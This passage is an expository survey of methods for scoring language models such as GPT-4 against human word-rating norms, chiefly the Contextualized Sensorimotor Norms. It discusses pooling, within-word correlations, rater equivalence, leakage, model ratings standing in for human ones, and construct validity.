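Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, argue that a model can form human-like concepts just by learning to predict text. Their main evidence comes from Llama 3 70B, trained only on text, with no further training to follow instructions. They asked it for the word that matched a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". Given 24 examples of the task, it produced the exact word 89% of the time.

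The researchers then used the model's internal representation of each description to predict people's judgments. Using descriptions avoids ambiguity in words such as "bat", because a definition makes clear whether the word means the animal or the club. Across 52 pairs of a category and a feature, such as animals and speed, the median rank correlation with people's judgments was 0.82. The correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of the pairs.

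These results are impressive for a model that had never seen an animal. They don't directly contradict those of Xu, Peng and colleagues, because the two groups asked about different things. People often write that cheetahs are fast, but they rarely write about how strongly they experience the word "cheetah" through hearing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also read their predictions from inside the model instead of asking it for ratings, so they could pick up information that the model might not have used in an answer.

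They also found limits. In one test, people had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's representations predicted 52% of these choices, compared with 33% for guessing and an estimated maximum of about 68%, based on how often people agreed with each other. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues accept that such information may be hard to learn efficiently from language, or may be missing from it.

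## Scoring a model against human ratings

GPT-4's ratings of words in context correlated with human ratings at 0.55 to 0.75, depending on which of the six senses was rated. When Trott pooled the ratings for all six senses, the correlation was 0.84.

The increase comes from differences between the scales, such as the generally high ratings for sight and low ones for taste. A model that gave every sentence a 3 for sight and a 0 for taste would score fairly well on the long column, even though its ratings wouldn't distinguish a fish market from a stock market on either scale.

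Pooling helped GPT-4 much less on the parts of the body, probably because people's average ratings for the body parts are closer together. Its pooled score was 0.64, no higher than its score for the hand and arm alone. GPT-4 therefore did 0.20 better on the senses than on actions with pooled ratings, but only 0.10 better when the scores for single scales are averaged. A tester who wants to know whether a model can order sentences by smell needs the score for smell alone. GPT-4's pooled scores, 0.84 for the senses and 0.64 for actions, are the ones to compare with Trott and Bergen's figures for agreement between raters, which are also pooled (0.64 for the senses and 0.47 for actions).

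### Pooling words

The same problem can arise on a single scale. Suppose people rate two words for touch in four sentences each, and two models do the same:

| Word | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5, 4.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| Second | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |

Model A predicts each word's average rating correctly but doesn't account for the sentences. Its ratings have a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with human ratings and a rank correlation of 0.89. Model B reproduces every effect of the sentences but doesn't distinguish between the two words, and its Pearson correlation is only 0.32.

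Most of the variance in the human ratings lies between the two words (2.25), and very little lies between sentences containing the same word (0.25). If *B* is the variance between words and *W* the variance within them, a model that matches the word averages and nothing else scores

r = √(B / (B + W)).

Here that is √(2.25/2.5), or 0.95. The more the words in a test differ from one another, the closer this score gets to 1.

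Machine translation researchers have met this problem with real data when checking automatic scoring programs against human scores for several translations of each text. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) includes a deliberately uninformative program that gives every translation of a text the same score. With all the texts pooled, the program's correlation with human scores was 0.246, and it ranked 15th. Within texts, the correlation was 0, and the program fell to 25th.

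Researchers in that field have not settled on one method. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), the field's annual competition had usually averaged the correlations within each text, but the 2021 competition pooled the scores. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) compared 12 measures, combining four ways of grouping the scores with three correlation coefficients. No two measures ranked the scoring programs the same way, and the rankings differed more between measures that grouped the scores differently.

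### Scoring the effect of the sentence

The simplest remedy is to subtract each word's average before calculating the correlation. If h_ws is the human rating of word *w* in sentence *s*, m_ws is the model's rating, and h̄_w and m̄_w are their averages over that word's sentences, the tester correlates

h_ws − h̄_w with m_ws − m̄_w.

In the example, the human ratings of both words become 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Model B's ratings become identical to these, so it scores 1. Model A's all become 0, so its correlation is undefined and the tester should count it as 0. With only four sentences per word, a separate correlation for each word would be mostly noise, so it is better to combine the adjusted ratings for all the words and calculate one correlation.

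A more intuitive score is the share of sentence pairs that the model puts in the right order. Each word's four sentences make six pairs. In the example, people's ratings differ in four of those pairs for each word, or eight across the two words. Model B orders all eight correctly. Model A ties every pair, so it scores 0%, or 50% if the tester gives half credit for ties. Half credit seems fairer, since a model that guessed at random would also score about 50%.

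Testers also need to handle ties in the human ratings carefully. The uninformative translation program scored 0.429 on a measure that counts a tie as correct when people's scores also tie. Average ratings rarely tie exactly, but small differences between them may be due to chance. In the earlier example with 18 raters, chance differences had a standard deviation of 0.33, so a tester could count only pairs that people rated at least two-thirds of a point apart, provided they choose this threshold before looking at the model's ratings.

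The human ceiling is lower for these measures than for a pooled correlation. If differences between uses of a word have a reliability of 0.80, as calculated earlier for 18 raters, the ceiling is √0.80, or about 0.89. Trott and Bergen's ratings and GPT-4's ratings are both public, so anyone can calculate GPT-4's within-word scores.

Scoring changes separately has a precedent. *CoSimLex* (Armendariz, Purver and colleagues, 2019) collected judgments of how similar two words are in different contexts. *BRUMS at SemEval-2020 Task 3* (2020) describes a competition that used 340 English pairs from CoSimLex and smaller sets in Croatian, Slovenian and Finnish. One part scored how well a program predicted the similarity of two words in each context, and another scored how well it predicted the change between contexts. Predicting the change is closer to the purpose of the Contextualized Sensorimotor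 Norms, because subtracting one rating from the other removes the two words' general similarity.

A model can still get a good within-word score without combining the word and its context. It might give "market" a high smell rating in "He liked the fish market" only because "fish" is there. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, tested for this by hiding the ambiguous word. They then calculated how much of the model's performance remained:

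context bias = (M_C − M_L) / (M_full − M_L).

M_full is the score with the whole sentence, M_C is the score with the word hidden, and M_L is the score with everything hidden, so the model can only learn which answers are common. If M_full is 0.60, M_C is 0.45 and M_L is 0, the model's context bias is 0.75.

On the Word in Context dataset, BERT's context bias was close to 1, so it hardly needed the ambiguous word. For example, BERT correctly answered that "breed" has different meanings in "a new breed of entrepreneurs" and "the breed of tulip", and it gave the same answer with "breed" hidden. People changed their answer when they couldn't see the word, since "type" would fit both sentences in the same sense. Liu and colleagues found that people generally depended much more than BERT on having both the word and its context.

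For sensorimotor ratings, some context bias is reasonable, because people would probably also guess that something described as "fish" smells. To judge whether the model's bias is excessive, the tester therefore needs ratings from people who can't see the word.

### How many raters does the model match?

Trott had leave-one-out correlations for six sets of ratings, counting the senses and actions separately. On every set except SimVerb-3500, GPT-4 correlated with the average at least as well as the typical rater did. Matching the typical rater is a modest standard. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings correlated with the group average better than those of 29 of 36 participants, but only about as well as the average of two randomly chosen people.

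*Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Trott, 2024) turns this comparison into a measure called the "number needed to beat", the smallest number of raters whose average matches the published ratings better than the model does. Trott recruited new raters online for four kinds of rating and divided the items into lists, aiming for about ten raters per list. After excluding careless raters, Trott drew many random groups of different sizes from each list, starting from one person, then averaged each group's ratings and correlated them with the published ones. The number needed to beat was the smallest group size at which these correlations were significantly higher than GPT-4's on the same items.

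| Ratings | GPT-4's rank correlation | Average rater's rank correlation | Number needed, rank correlation | Number needed, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness in context | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 | 1 |
| Concreteness in context | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 | much the same |
| Iconicity of isolated words | 0.595 | 0.37 | 5 or 8 | 7 |
| Valence in context | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 | none found |

For iconicity, the number of human raters needed to beat GPT-4 was 5 when Trott tested the ratio of the two correlations and 8 when testing the difference. For valence, no group was large enough to beat GPT-4 on Pearson's correlation. Trott suggests it may make sense to use whichever measure gives the lower number, to avoid overestimating the model.

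The number needed to beat can be large because individual raters did poorly rather than because the model did well. GPT-4 matched the published ratings better for concreteness than for valence, but more people were needed to beat it on valence because individual raters did worse there. The measure is useful for deciding how many people to pay, but less useful for comparing how well a model has learned two kinds of meaning.

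We can check the results against what we would expect if raters were interchangeable. If the average rater correlates with the published ratings at *c*, and two raters correlate with each other at *r*, the average of *k* raters should correlate with the published ratings at

c_k = c · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

For concreteness ratings, *c* is 0.67, which implies an *r* of about 0.46. The formula then gives 0.78 for two raters and 0.84 for three. GPT-4's score of 0.80 lies between them, so the number needed should be three, as Trott found. The same calculation gives two for relatedness and five for iconicity. For valence it gives four, whereas Trott found 11.

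The new valence raters may have shared errors that averaging couldn't remove. The figure of 11 is also based on little data. There were 142 valence raters for 17 lists, or about eight per list, so probably only a few lists had the 11 raters needed for a group. Trott's test at that size used 512 groups, and a single list could supply up to 500 of them, so the result may come from as few as two lists. Groups from the same list also share members, which makes the test look more certain than it is. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4 matched the average of at least several raters on valence.

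Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) describe a more general version of the measure, called rater equivalence, in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. They warn that a poor method of combining people's answers makes the group perform worse, so the model looks better by comparison. With word ratings, for example, a plain average gives more influence to people who use the whole scale than to people who stay near the middle.

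They also recommend scoring a model against one rater at a time when raters have real differences of opinion. This wouldn't solve the problem of words that divide the raters, such as "deed". If half the raters answer 1 and half answer 5, a model that answers 3 still has the lowest average squared error against individual raters. To penalise that answer, a tester would have to compare the distribution of the model's answers with the distribution of people's answers.

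Trott also added GPT-4 to the human groups as an extra rater. This improved the average concreteness ratings of groups smaller than six and the average relatedness ratings of groups smaller than four. GPT-4's errors must have been at least partly different from people's, because a rater who made the same errors would not have helped.

### Finding systematic errors

The correlation summarises a model's errors fairly well if they are scattered at random, but it can hide a serious weakness if they fall mainly on one kind of item. GPT-4's relatedness ratings in RAW-C correlated with people's at 0.82, but Trott found that the errors were larger when the two uses of a word had different senses. In each of the 20 worst cases, GPT-4 overrated how related two different meanings were, such as those in "red cape" and "rocky cape", or in toasting a strudel and toasting a host.

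Trott then used a regression to predict people's ratings from GPT-4's rating and whether the two uses shared a sense. When GPT-4 rates a pair 3, the regression predicts a human rating of about 3.3 if the two uses share a sense, but only 2.33 if they don't. GPT-4's ratings therefore don't fully capture how a difference in sense affects people's ratings.

The regression is better evidence than the direct comparison of ratings, because the two scales may have differed. The human ratings in RAW-C run from 0 to 4, while Trott's study of small crowds describes GPT-4 as using a scale from 1 to 5. The regression predicts a human rating of about 0 when GPT-4 answers 1 for different senses, and about 4 when it answers 5 for the same sense, as we would expect if the scales were a point apart. In that case, the difference in scales would explain some of GPT-4's apparent overrating of how related different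 senses are, and its main error would be underrating the relatedness of uses that share a sense.

GPT-4 separated the senses less than people did. People's average ratings for same-sense and different-sense pairs were 2.15 points apart, while the regression implies a gap of only about 1.5 points for GPT-4. Raising or lowering every rating by a point wouldn't change that gap. A rank correlation over all 672 pairs can be high even with this smaller gap, because most same-sense pairs still rank above most different-sense pairs.

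GPT-4 also rated opposites in SimVerb-3500 as 2.53 points more similar than people did, on average, and overrated the similarity of related pairs such as "win" and "defeat". On SimLex-999 its errors were larger for concrete pairs than for abstract ones, and larger for verbs than for adjectives. Trott describes these analyses as exploratory. A tester who looks through enough categories will find one with large errors by chance, so it is better to choose a few categories in advance and check any surprising results on new items.

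### Replacing human ratings in a study

Psychologists who want to use a model's ratings need to know whether those ratings would lead to the same conclusions as human ratings. In a substitution analysis, the researcher repeats a study with the model's ratings in place of the human ratings and compares the results.

Trott and Bergen did this with the sensorimotor distances in their norms. The averages for people and for GPT-4 were:

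| Two uses of a word | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Homonym, different senses | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Polysemous word, different senses | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Homonym, same sense | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Polysemous word, same sense | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A researcher with only GPT-4's ratings would have reached the same main conclusions: a word's sensory and bodily associations change when its sense changes, and they change more for homonyms. GPT-4's sensorimotor ratings separated the senses slightly more than people's did, but its relatedness ratings separated them less, so its error at sense boundaries appears to depend on what it is asked to rate.

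GPT-4's ratings reproduced the relationship between sensorimotor strength and sense dominance less well. Using cube-root strength, Trott and Bergen found a coefficient of 0.28 with human ratings and 0.08 with GPT-4's, which was still statistically significant. When they used the highest single rating instead, human ratings gave a coefficient of 0.26, but GPT-4's showed no significant relationship. A researcher who had chosen that measure and used only GPT-4 would have missed the effect.

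This would have been hard to predict from the correlation between GPT-4's cube-root strength and people's, which was 0.70. If GPT-4's ratings were just a noisier version of people's with the same spread, we would expect the coefficient to fall from 0.28 to about 0.20, but it fell to 0.08. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 is worse at capturing differences between uses of the same word. The dominance analysis depends more on these differences because it adjusts for each word's overall level, while the correlation pools different words.

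Replacing human ratings with a model's can also look more successful than it is. Trott used a regression to predict people's relatedness judgments from measures including sensorimotor distance, BERT's distributional distance and the dictionary sense boundary. The regression explained 71.9% of the variance with human sensorimotor ratings and 71.8% with GPT-4's, but BERT's distance and the sense boundary could account for most of the explained variance in both cases. The coefficients for sensorimotor distance were further apart, at −3.42 with human ratings and −2.36 with GPT-4's, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

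To compare two such coefficients, Trott used

z = (β₁ − β₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors. For sensorimotor distance this gives a difference of about 1.8 standard errors. The formula treats the two estimates as independent, but they come from the same sentence pairs. It would be more accurate to resample the words many times, repeat both regressions on each sample and see how much the difference between the coefficients varies.

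Another of Trott's analyses used eight properties of words to predict their iconicity. None of the effects changed direction when GPT-4's iconicity ratings replaced people's, but three changed significantly in size, including those of word frequency and age of acquisition. GPT-4's ratings would probably be good enough for a study of whether an effect is positive or negative, but not for one that compares the sizes of effects.

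Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the common practice of using agreement figures alone to justify replacing human ratings with model ratings. Kim proposes a statistical method that combines the two, with more human ratings for the kinds of item on which the model predicts people poorly. For ambiguous words, that could mean paying people to rate the less dominant senses and relying more on the model for the others.

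### Comparing how the scales relate

Correlations for separate scales don't show how the scales relate to one another. People's ratings for smell and taste tend to rise and fall together, as do those for the foot and torso. To compare these relationships, a tester calculates the correlation between every pair of scales, once from the human ratings and once from the model's. The 11 sensorimotor scales make 55 pairs, so the tester gets two sets of 55 correlations and then correlates the two sets.

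Trott and Bergen obtained a match of 0.88 for GPT-4's ratings of words in context, or 0.81 using ranks. GPT-4's ratings for smell and taste correlated at 0.81, and those for taste and the mouth at 0.64. The largest disagreement with people was over the head and the hand, whose ratings had a correlation 0.36 higher in GPT-4's answers than in people's. To check that the match wasn't chance, Trott and Bergen used a Mantel test, which shuffles the scales in one set thousands of times and recalculates the match each time.

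The match was lower, at 0.65, for the nine Glasgow scales in Trott's earlier study. People tended to rate positive words as more arousing (a correlation of 0.31), while GPT-4 had a slight tendency to rate them as less arousing (−0.16). Size and dominance were also more strongly correlated in GPT-4's ratings than in people's (0.38 compared with 0.09). A researcher who used GPT-4's ratings to find out whether pleasant words are also exciting would get the wrong answer, even though those ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

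A model can match the human correlations between scales and still rate sentences wrongly, so a good match can't replace the ordinary correlations between model and human ratings. Suppose we swapped all 11 of a model's ratings for "fish market" with those for "stock market", and did the same with every other pair of sentences. The ratings would now belong to the wrong sentences, but the correlations between the model's scales would stay exactly the same. A model that only recognised food would also reproduce the link between smell and taste.

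### What a test report should state

Conde, González and colleagues recommend always calculating both Pearson's correlation and the rank correlation, and repeating them with ratings rounded to whole numbers. If rounding lowers the score a lot, much of the agreement came from differences too small for a person to notice, such as 1.01 against 1.02. The practical guide by Conde, Grandury and colleagues adds that researchers often leave out the settings others would need to repeat the test. A useful report would include:

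- the exact model version, prompt and temperature, and how the tester turned answers or embeddings into ratings
- whether the conclusions concern only the models tested or language models in general, a distinction that *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) asks researchers to make because reliability figures are higher for the narrower claim
- the human ratings used, the number of raters per item, and any items left out
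- both correlations for each scale separately, with the mean and standard deviation of the human and model ratings
- for words in context, a within-word score, the treatment of ties, and the score with the ambiguous word hidden
- a human comparison calculated in the same way as the model's score, with the number of people it represents
- a margin of error found by resampling whole words, since sentences that share a word aren't independent
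- the kinds of item with the largest errors, including pairs that cross a sense boundary
- the result of every substitution analysis the tester tried, including any in which the conclusion changed

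## What agreement with the ratings does and does not show

GPT-4's ratings of how strongly words in context evoke smell have a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's. One could conclude that GPT-4 knows what the words mean, that it has something like the experience of smelling, or only that written text contains enough information to predict people's ratings.

Sensorimotor ratings cover a small part of what a word means. Trout and salmon probably get nearly the same 11 ratings, so a model could match all of them and still confuse the two fish. A high score on smell supports only the claim that the model can predict how strongly people associate these words with smell, and even that requires ruling out shortcuts such as recognising which words name foods.

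The score is not evidence either way about whether the model has experiences. Someone born without a sense of smell could learn from conversation which places smell, such as fish markets. When other people rate smells, we treat their answers as reports of experience because we already have good reasons to think they can smell. GPT-4 learned from text written by people who can smell, so we would expect similar answers from it whether or not it experienced anything.

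The conclusion about text is the best supported, but GPT-4 is a poor model for testing it because it learned from images as well as text. OpenAI also trained it using people's feedback on its answers, and Trott notes that this feedback adds something beyond the patterns of words in text. The success of probes on BERT, which learned only from text, is better evidence.

Even if text contains the information, people may not have learned it that way. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (2026) discusses this problem for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. If the probabilities a language model assigns to words explain people's answers on a test of this ability, people could in principle have acquired it from language alone, but this doesn't show that they did. If the experimental conditions explain something the probabilities don't, one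 might infer that the human ability also depends on something other than language. That inference is risky, because a better language model might explain the remainder. Models like GPT-3 also learn from hundreds of billions of words, which Trott describes as many orders of magnitude more than a person encounters while growing up, and most people can also learn about the things words refer to by encountering them directly.

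### What a low score could mean

GPT-4's ratings for the head correlate with people's at only 0.45. A tester should check how well the raters agreed with each other before concluding that GPT-4 hasn't learned which words involve the head. Trott and Bergen report agreement only for all five body parts combined. Suppose two raters' answers for the head correlate at just 0.05. With 20 raters per sentence, the averages would have a reliability of 1/1.95, or 0.51, and the human ceiling, the highest correlation anyone could expect, would be 0.72. GPT-4's 0.45 would be 63% of that ceiling. The individual responses are public, so a tester can replace the invented 0.05 with the real figure.

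Raters can disagree because they were careless or because a word evokes different things for different people. Trott points out that when raters fall into distinct groups, their average may not be a coherent thing to measure. A model that matched one group perfectly could still score poorly against the average of two groups.

If the raters agreed well with each other, a poor match between their ratings and the model's may be due to the question. Conde and colleagues consider a model's ratings of little use as a replacement for people's if the two correlate below about 0.7. By that standard, only two of GPT-4's 11 sensorimotor scales in context, touch and smell, are good enough. Conde and colleagues say a lower correlation could mean that the model lacks the information or that the researcher made a mistake. The threshold is a guide to whether the ratings are useful, but it can't show which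 of these explanations is right.

Trying another method can help show whether a model scores low because it lacks information about word meaning. For example, GPT-4o-mini's scores on new words rose sharply after Wu and colleagues trained it on human ratings, which suggests that missing information was not the main problem.

The evidence that a model lacks some knowledge is strongest when the raters agree with each other and a probe, several prompts and some training on ratings have all failed to reproduce their ratings. Few published results meet that standard. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's very low score on self-motion doesn't, because a much smaller Google model did far better on the same scale. Gemini's score may again come from how it answers rather than from missing knowledge.

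### Judging by behaviour or by training

A measure has construct validity if it measures what researchers intend it to measure. Trott describes two ways to decide whether a model's ratings have it.

One way to interpret agreement with human ratings is to judge a model by its behaviour alone, which Trott calls the "duck test". By this test, researchers can rely on a model's ratings if they match people's. Anyone can measure the match, but the test doesn't address the objection that a language model is the wrong kind of system to make such judgments at all.

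Probably the strongest reply to the duck test is Pavlick's argument that performance is not the same as competence. Two models could get the same score on the Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms even if one combines what it has learned about "fish" and "market" and the other has memorized the published ratings. Pavlick therefore wants evidence about how models work inside, and cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model's encoding of Pierre Curie's field to make it medicine. The model's predictions about Curie's professional accomplishments changed accordingly, which is evidence that it was using the edited information.

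A defender of the duck test could answer that the two imaginary models would behave differently on new sentences, so we need more testing. More testing works for simple recall, but less well when two methods give the same answers on every sentence a tester thinks to try. Pavlick accepts that looking inside a model holds it to a higher standard than we apply to people, and applies the same standard to failures, so a low score doesn't prove that a model represents words differently from people.

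The other way is to ask what a system trained mainly on text could know in principle. It might be a credible source on whether a word is a noun but not on morality or the physical world. Conde and colleagues give smell and taste as examples. Models have no training on either, so a researcher might consider models unsuitable for questions about them, unless the aim is to find out what text reveals. Most people who use norms to test a model have that aim, so the objection applies mainly to using a model's ratings in place of people's.

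It is also unclear who should decide what a model could know. Trott gives iconicity as a borderline case. Judging whether "slurp" resembles its meaning requires knowing the word's form, which a language model doesn't receive explicitly, but some evidence suggests that models learn how their tokens are spelled.

Pavlick answers the in-principle objection by arguing that people also learn many meanings second-hand. For example, Pavlick tells readers about a grandmother, Jean Pavlick. Almost none of them have met her, but they can use her name to refer to her because they learned it from someone who knows her. A model that learns "red" or "soft" from text is in a similar position, because the text comes from people who have seen red things and felt soft ones. Pavlick also cites research showing that children blind from birth develop language largely as sighted children do.

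The example of blind children shows that a child can do without sight, but it is only partly convincing for text-only models, which lack much more. Blind children can still touch things, hear them and talk to people about them. Even so, the example makes it hard to rule out a whole kind of knowledge just because a system lacks the corresponding sense.

The better approach depends on the purpose. A psychologist who wants to match words for concreteness mostly needs ratings that behave like people's, and can check that directly. Someone who wants to know how a model represents smell needs evidence from inside the model. In both cases, it also matters which people the model is compared with, because agreement with one group doesn't make its ratings valid for another. Trott cites studies in which models' moral judgments matched those of English-speaking participants well but matched judgments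 from around the world less well.

### Ratings are reports of experience

Comparing a model with human ratings treats those ratings as the standard, but they are only people's reports about their experience. Connell and Lynott (2016), in *Do we know what we're simulating?*, argue that people can't report all of that experience. On their account, when people understand a word, they automatically and unconsciously replay some past sensory experience, which the paper calls simulation. To rate the word, people have to turn that simulation into conscious imagery, and they lose some information in the process.

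Connell and Lynott compared two kinds of rating for 554 words. One group of raters had rated each word separately for five senses, from 0 to 5. Another group had given each word a single rating, from 1 to 7, for the overall sensory experience it evoked. The five separate ratings together explained only 13% of the variation in the single rating. The sight and smell ratings helped predict the single rating, but the hearing, taste and touch ratings had no reliable relationship with it. "Rhyme" averaged 4.68 for hearing and "pat" averaged 4.29 for touch, yet both had single ratings below 2.

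This mismatch doesn't show which ratings are better. The questions also differed, because for the single rating people judged the sensations they had while reading the word. Connell and Lynott therefore tested which ratings better predicted how quickly and accurately people recognise words, a task that doesn't require them to think about their senses. The separate ratings were better predictors, which suggests that the single rating had missed something real.

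The Lancaster norms and the Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms both use separate scales, so they should lose less information. They still depend on what people can notice and report. People with aphantasia can't form mental images at will. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025) describes a study by Cabbai and colleagues in which people with aphantasia listened to sounds such as a cat meowing. The researchers could decode sensory information from activity in the primary visual cortex when participants heard the sounds, even though they experienced no imagery, but not when participants deliberately tried to imagine something. Someone like this might rate "cat" low for sight even though visual areas of their brain respond to the idea of a cat. It is less clear how much these responses contribute to understanding, since people with aphantasia may do some tasks by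 using facts instead.

A model's score can therefore fall because of a correct rating. If it gave "rhyme" a high overall sensory rating because people hear rhymes, it would disagree with the raters who overlooked hearing. A tester could reduce this problem by also comparing the model's ratings with data that don't depend on people's reports. Vinaya and Coulson's EEG recordings would be a good choice because they cover 164 of Trott and Bergen's sentences. If the model's ratings predicted those brain responses as well as human ratings do, that would be evidence that the model matches more than the way people tend to answer rating questions.

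### Leakage

If the published ratings were in a model's training data, a good score could also come partly from memorization.

The version of GPT-4 that Trott tested had training data up to September 2021, according to OpenAI. RAW-C appeared in May 2021, so its relatedness ratings could have been in that data. The Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms appeared in March 2022, after the cutoff, which makes GPT-4's scores on them more trustworthy. Newer models' scores no longer have that advantage. Both datasets are on GitHub, and the sensorimotor norms are also on Hugging Face, where many developers download data.

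Older norms could also raise a model's scores. The Lancaster norms date from 2019, and a model that had memorized their ratings for "market" could repeat them for all four sentences. It might score fairly well on many scales, but the sensorimotor distance between any two uses of "market" would be 0. GPT-4's distances correlated with people's at 0.58, so it must have done more than repeat the Lancaster ratings.

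GPT-4 can't have reproduced all of RAW-C's ratings from memory either. If it had, its ratings would have correlated with the published averages at nearly 1, and no group of new raters could have done better. The actual correlation was about 0.8, and Trott found that the average of just two new raters correlated more strongly.

Partial recall is harder to exclude. Suppose a model recalls a share *q* of the ratings exactly and has a correlation of *r* with people on the rest. If both groups of items have the same average and spread, its overall correlation is

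r_overall = q + (1 − q)·r.

With *q* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.6, the overall score is 0.72, but the model would score only 0.60 on new words.

The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on the ratings is to search its training data, but testers can do this only for fully open models such as Pythia, and a search for exact sentences could miss a copy in a different format. For other models, testers can use ratings published after the training cutoff, as Trott did with the iconicity norms from 2023. Conde and colleagues warn that outsiders can't necessarily verify the cutoff date a company gives.

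Trott also applied a method for detecting whether a model has seen a dataset and found no sign of leakage. Such methods can be used on closed models, but they produce false negatives. A model might have learned something from a table of ratings without being able to reproduce any line of it.

Researchers can also compare words that were in older datasets with words that weren't. For iconicity, Trott found that whether a word was in older datasets couldn't explain GPT-4's agreement with people. This comparison needs care because the words in older datasets may be more common, which could make them easier for a model to rate.

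### Fresh and withheld ratings

Collecting ratings for new sentences, and preferably new words, avoids most of these difficulties. Good new ratings of the old sentences should agree closely with the published ones, so a model that had memorised the published averages would do well on them too.

Detecting a leak takes many items. If a model scores 0.72 on old items and 0.60 on new ones, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors with 100 independent items in each set, and about 3 with 400 in each. The Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms have only 112 different words, so a comparison with them might detect a large leak but miss a small one.

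New ratings are fairly cheap. Conde and colleagues find that people give about 1,000 ratings an hour, and that 10 to 15 raters are usually enough for a reliability above 0.9. Collecting 15 ratings on each of 11 scales for 400 sentences would take 66 hours of raters' time, or about $800 at $12 an hour. The real cost would be higher, because sentences take longer to read than words and the action scales would need more raters.

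When researchers publish a collection, they could also withhold some ratings and score models on those items themselves. They could then test several models without collecting new data each time. Testing a closed model means sending the sentences to the company that runs it, but the ratings can stay private. The researchers should limit how often they report scores, because developers who could test repeatedly might choose whichever version happened to do best on the hidden items.

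### When model ratings and human ratings mix

Training a model on norms makes its score harder to interpret, even if the test uses different words. A high score then shows that the model can learn the rating task from examples, but not what it would have answered without them. Undisclosed training on norms would cause the same problem, and a tester might not notice. Conde and colleagues describe a study in which training GPT-4o-mini or a similar model on 2,000 English age-of-acquisition ratings hardly improved its agreement with people. They suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of English, or that the ratings were in its training data.

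The norms can also introduce circularity. Trott and Bergen suggest producing larger norms by combining human ratings with those of a model such as GPT-4. This may be a sensible way to get better estimates, but it would make the resulting norms a bad test of GPT-4.

Suppose GPT-4's ratings correlate with people's at *r*, and a new set of norms gives equal weight to both. If the two sets of ratings have the same spread, GPT-4's correlation with the new norms is

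r_new = √((1 + r)/2).

If GPT-4's ratings correlate with human ratings at *r* = 0.6, they would correlate at 0.89 with norms that average the two sets equally, assuming both sets have the same variance. Another model with similar errors would also score higher against these mixed norms. Anyone publishing mixed norms should therefore release the human ratings separately.

Trott warns that without human ratings as a check, datasets could "drift" towards the biases of language models. For example, GPT-4 rates opposites as too similar. If researchers added its similarity ratings to new norms, later models could get higher scores by making the same mistake, and psychologists might take the mistake for a fact about people. Human raters could also introduce model answers by asking a chatbot to do the job. Conde and colleagues recommend using model ratings only to supplement human datasets, and validating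 them against a sample of human judgments.

### How far the results extend

The Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms cover only 112 English words, each with two senses. Students at one university rated the words in sentences that Trott and Bergen wrote for experimental control. Trott and Bergen also left out words whose two uses the dictionaries didn't distinguish, so the set favours words whose senses differ clearly.

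These limits do little to weaken the finding that sensorimotor associations vary with context, because showing that the variation exists and follows a pattern doesn't require a large number of words. Ratings from the same pool of students differed more between senses than within them, and this pattern is consistent with other people's relatedness judgments and response times. Any errors in where the dictionaries put some sense boundaries would affect the comparison between senses but not the ratings themselves.

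The size of the variation is less certain. Words chosen at random might vary less from one context to another, and people who work in finance might have stronger sensory associations with a stock market than students do. The same differences also might not appear in another language.

These results would not support a general ranking of how well models know words. A correlation of 0.6 based on 112 independent words has a standard error of about 0.06, so models a few hundredths apart could easily change places with a different selection of words. Comparing models on the same words reduces this uncertainty somewhat but doesn't make the words representative. A model might do well on short sentences about lamb and markets and badly on long ones, rare senses or words with only one meaning. Rankings also change with the rating scale, as Chlapanis and colleagues' results for self-motion show.

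### Does a score predict performance on other tasks?

A score on a small challenge set would be more useful if models that did well on it also did well on other tasks. Trott and Bergen's results can't show whether this is so, because they analysed ratings from only one model, GPT-4. Its ratings reproduced some results about people, but that tests how useful the ratings are in research. It doesn't show whether the model would write better descriptions or give better advice about handling objects.

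A study by Chlapanis and colleagues gives some indirect reason for doubt. Two of the models that rated sensory meaning well did worse than an older model at listing associations for abstract words. So even closely related tasks about word meaning can give different impressions of the same model.

Training on multiple-choice questions about perception also did little to improve GPT-4o-mini's ratings in Wu and colleagues' study. The model still tended to do well and badly on the same words as before, with a correlation of 0.66. Perhaps answering questions about perception and rating words depend on different abilities. But the comparison was uneven, because the model trained on 25,938 ratings and only 800 questions. The study also measured how practising one task affects a model, not whether models that are good at one task are usually good at the other.

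To answer that question, a tester could give 20 or more models both the sensorimotor norms and a practical task, such as predicting what will happen when someone handles an object. A simple correlation between the two sets of scores could mislead, because more capable models tend to do better at most things. If *a* is the score on the norms, *b* the score on the practical task and *c* a measure of general ability, the correlation that remains after adjusting for general ability is

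r_ab·c = (r_ab − r_ac·r_bc) / √((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_bc²)).

Suppose the norms and the practical task correlate at 0.7, and each correlates with general ability at 0.8. After controlling for general ability, the correlation between them is 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17. The norms would then add little to a general test as a predictor of performance on the practical task. Also, 20 models would be too few to distinguish a correlation that small from chance.
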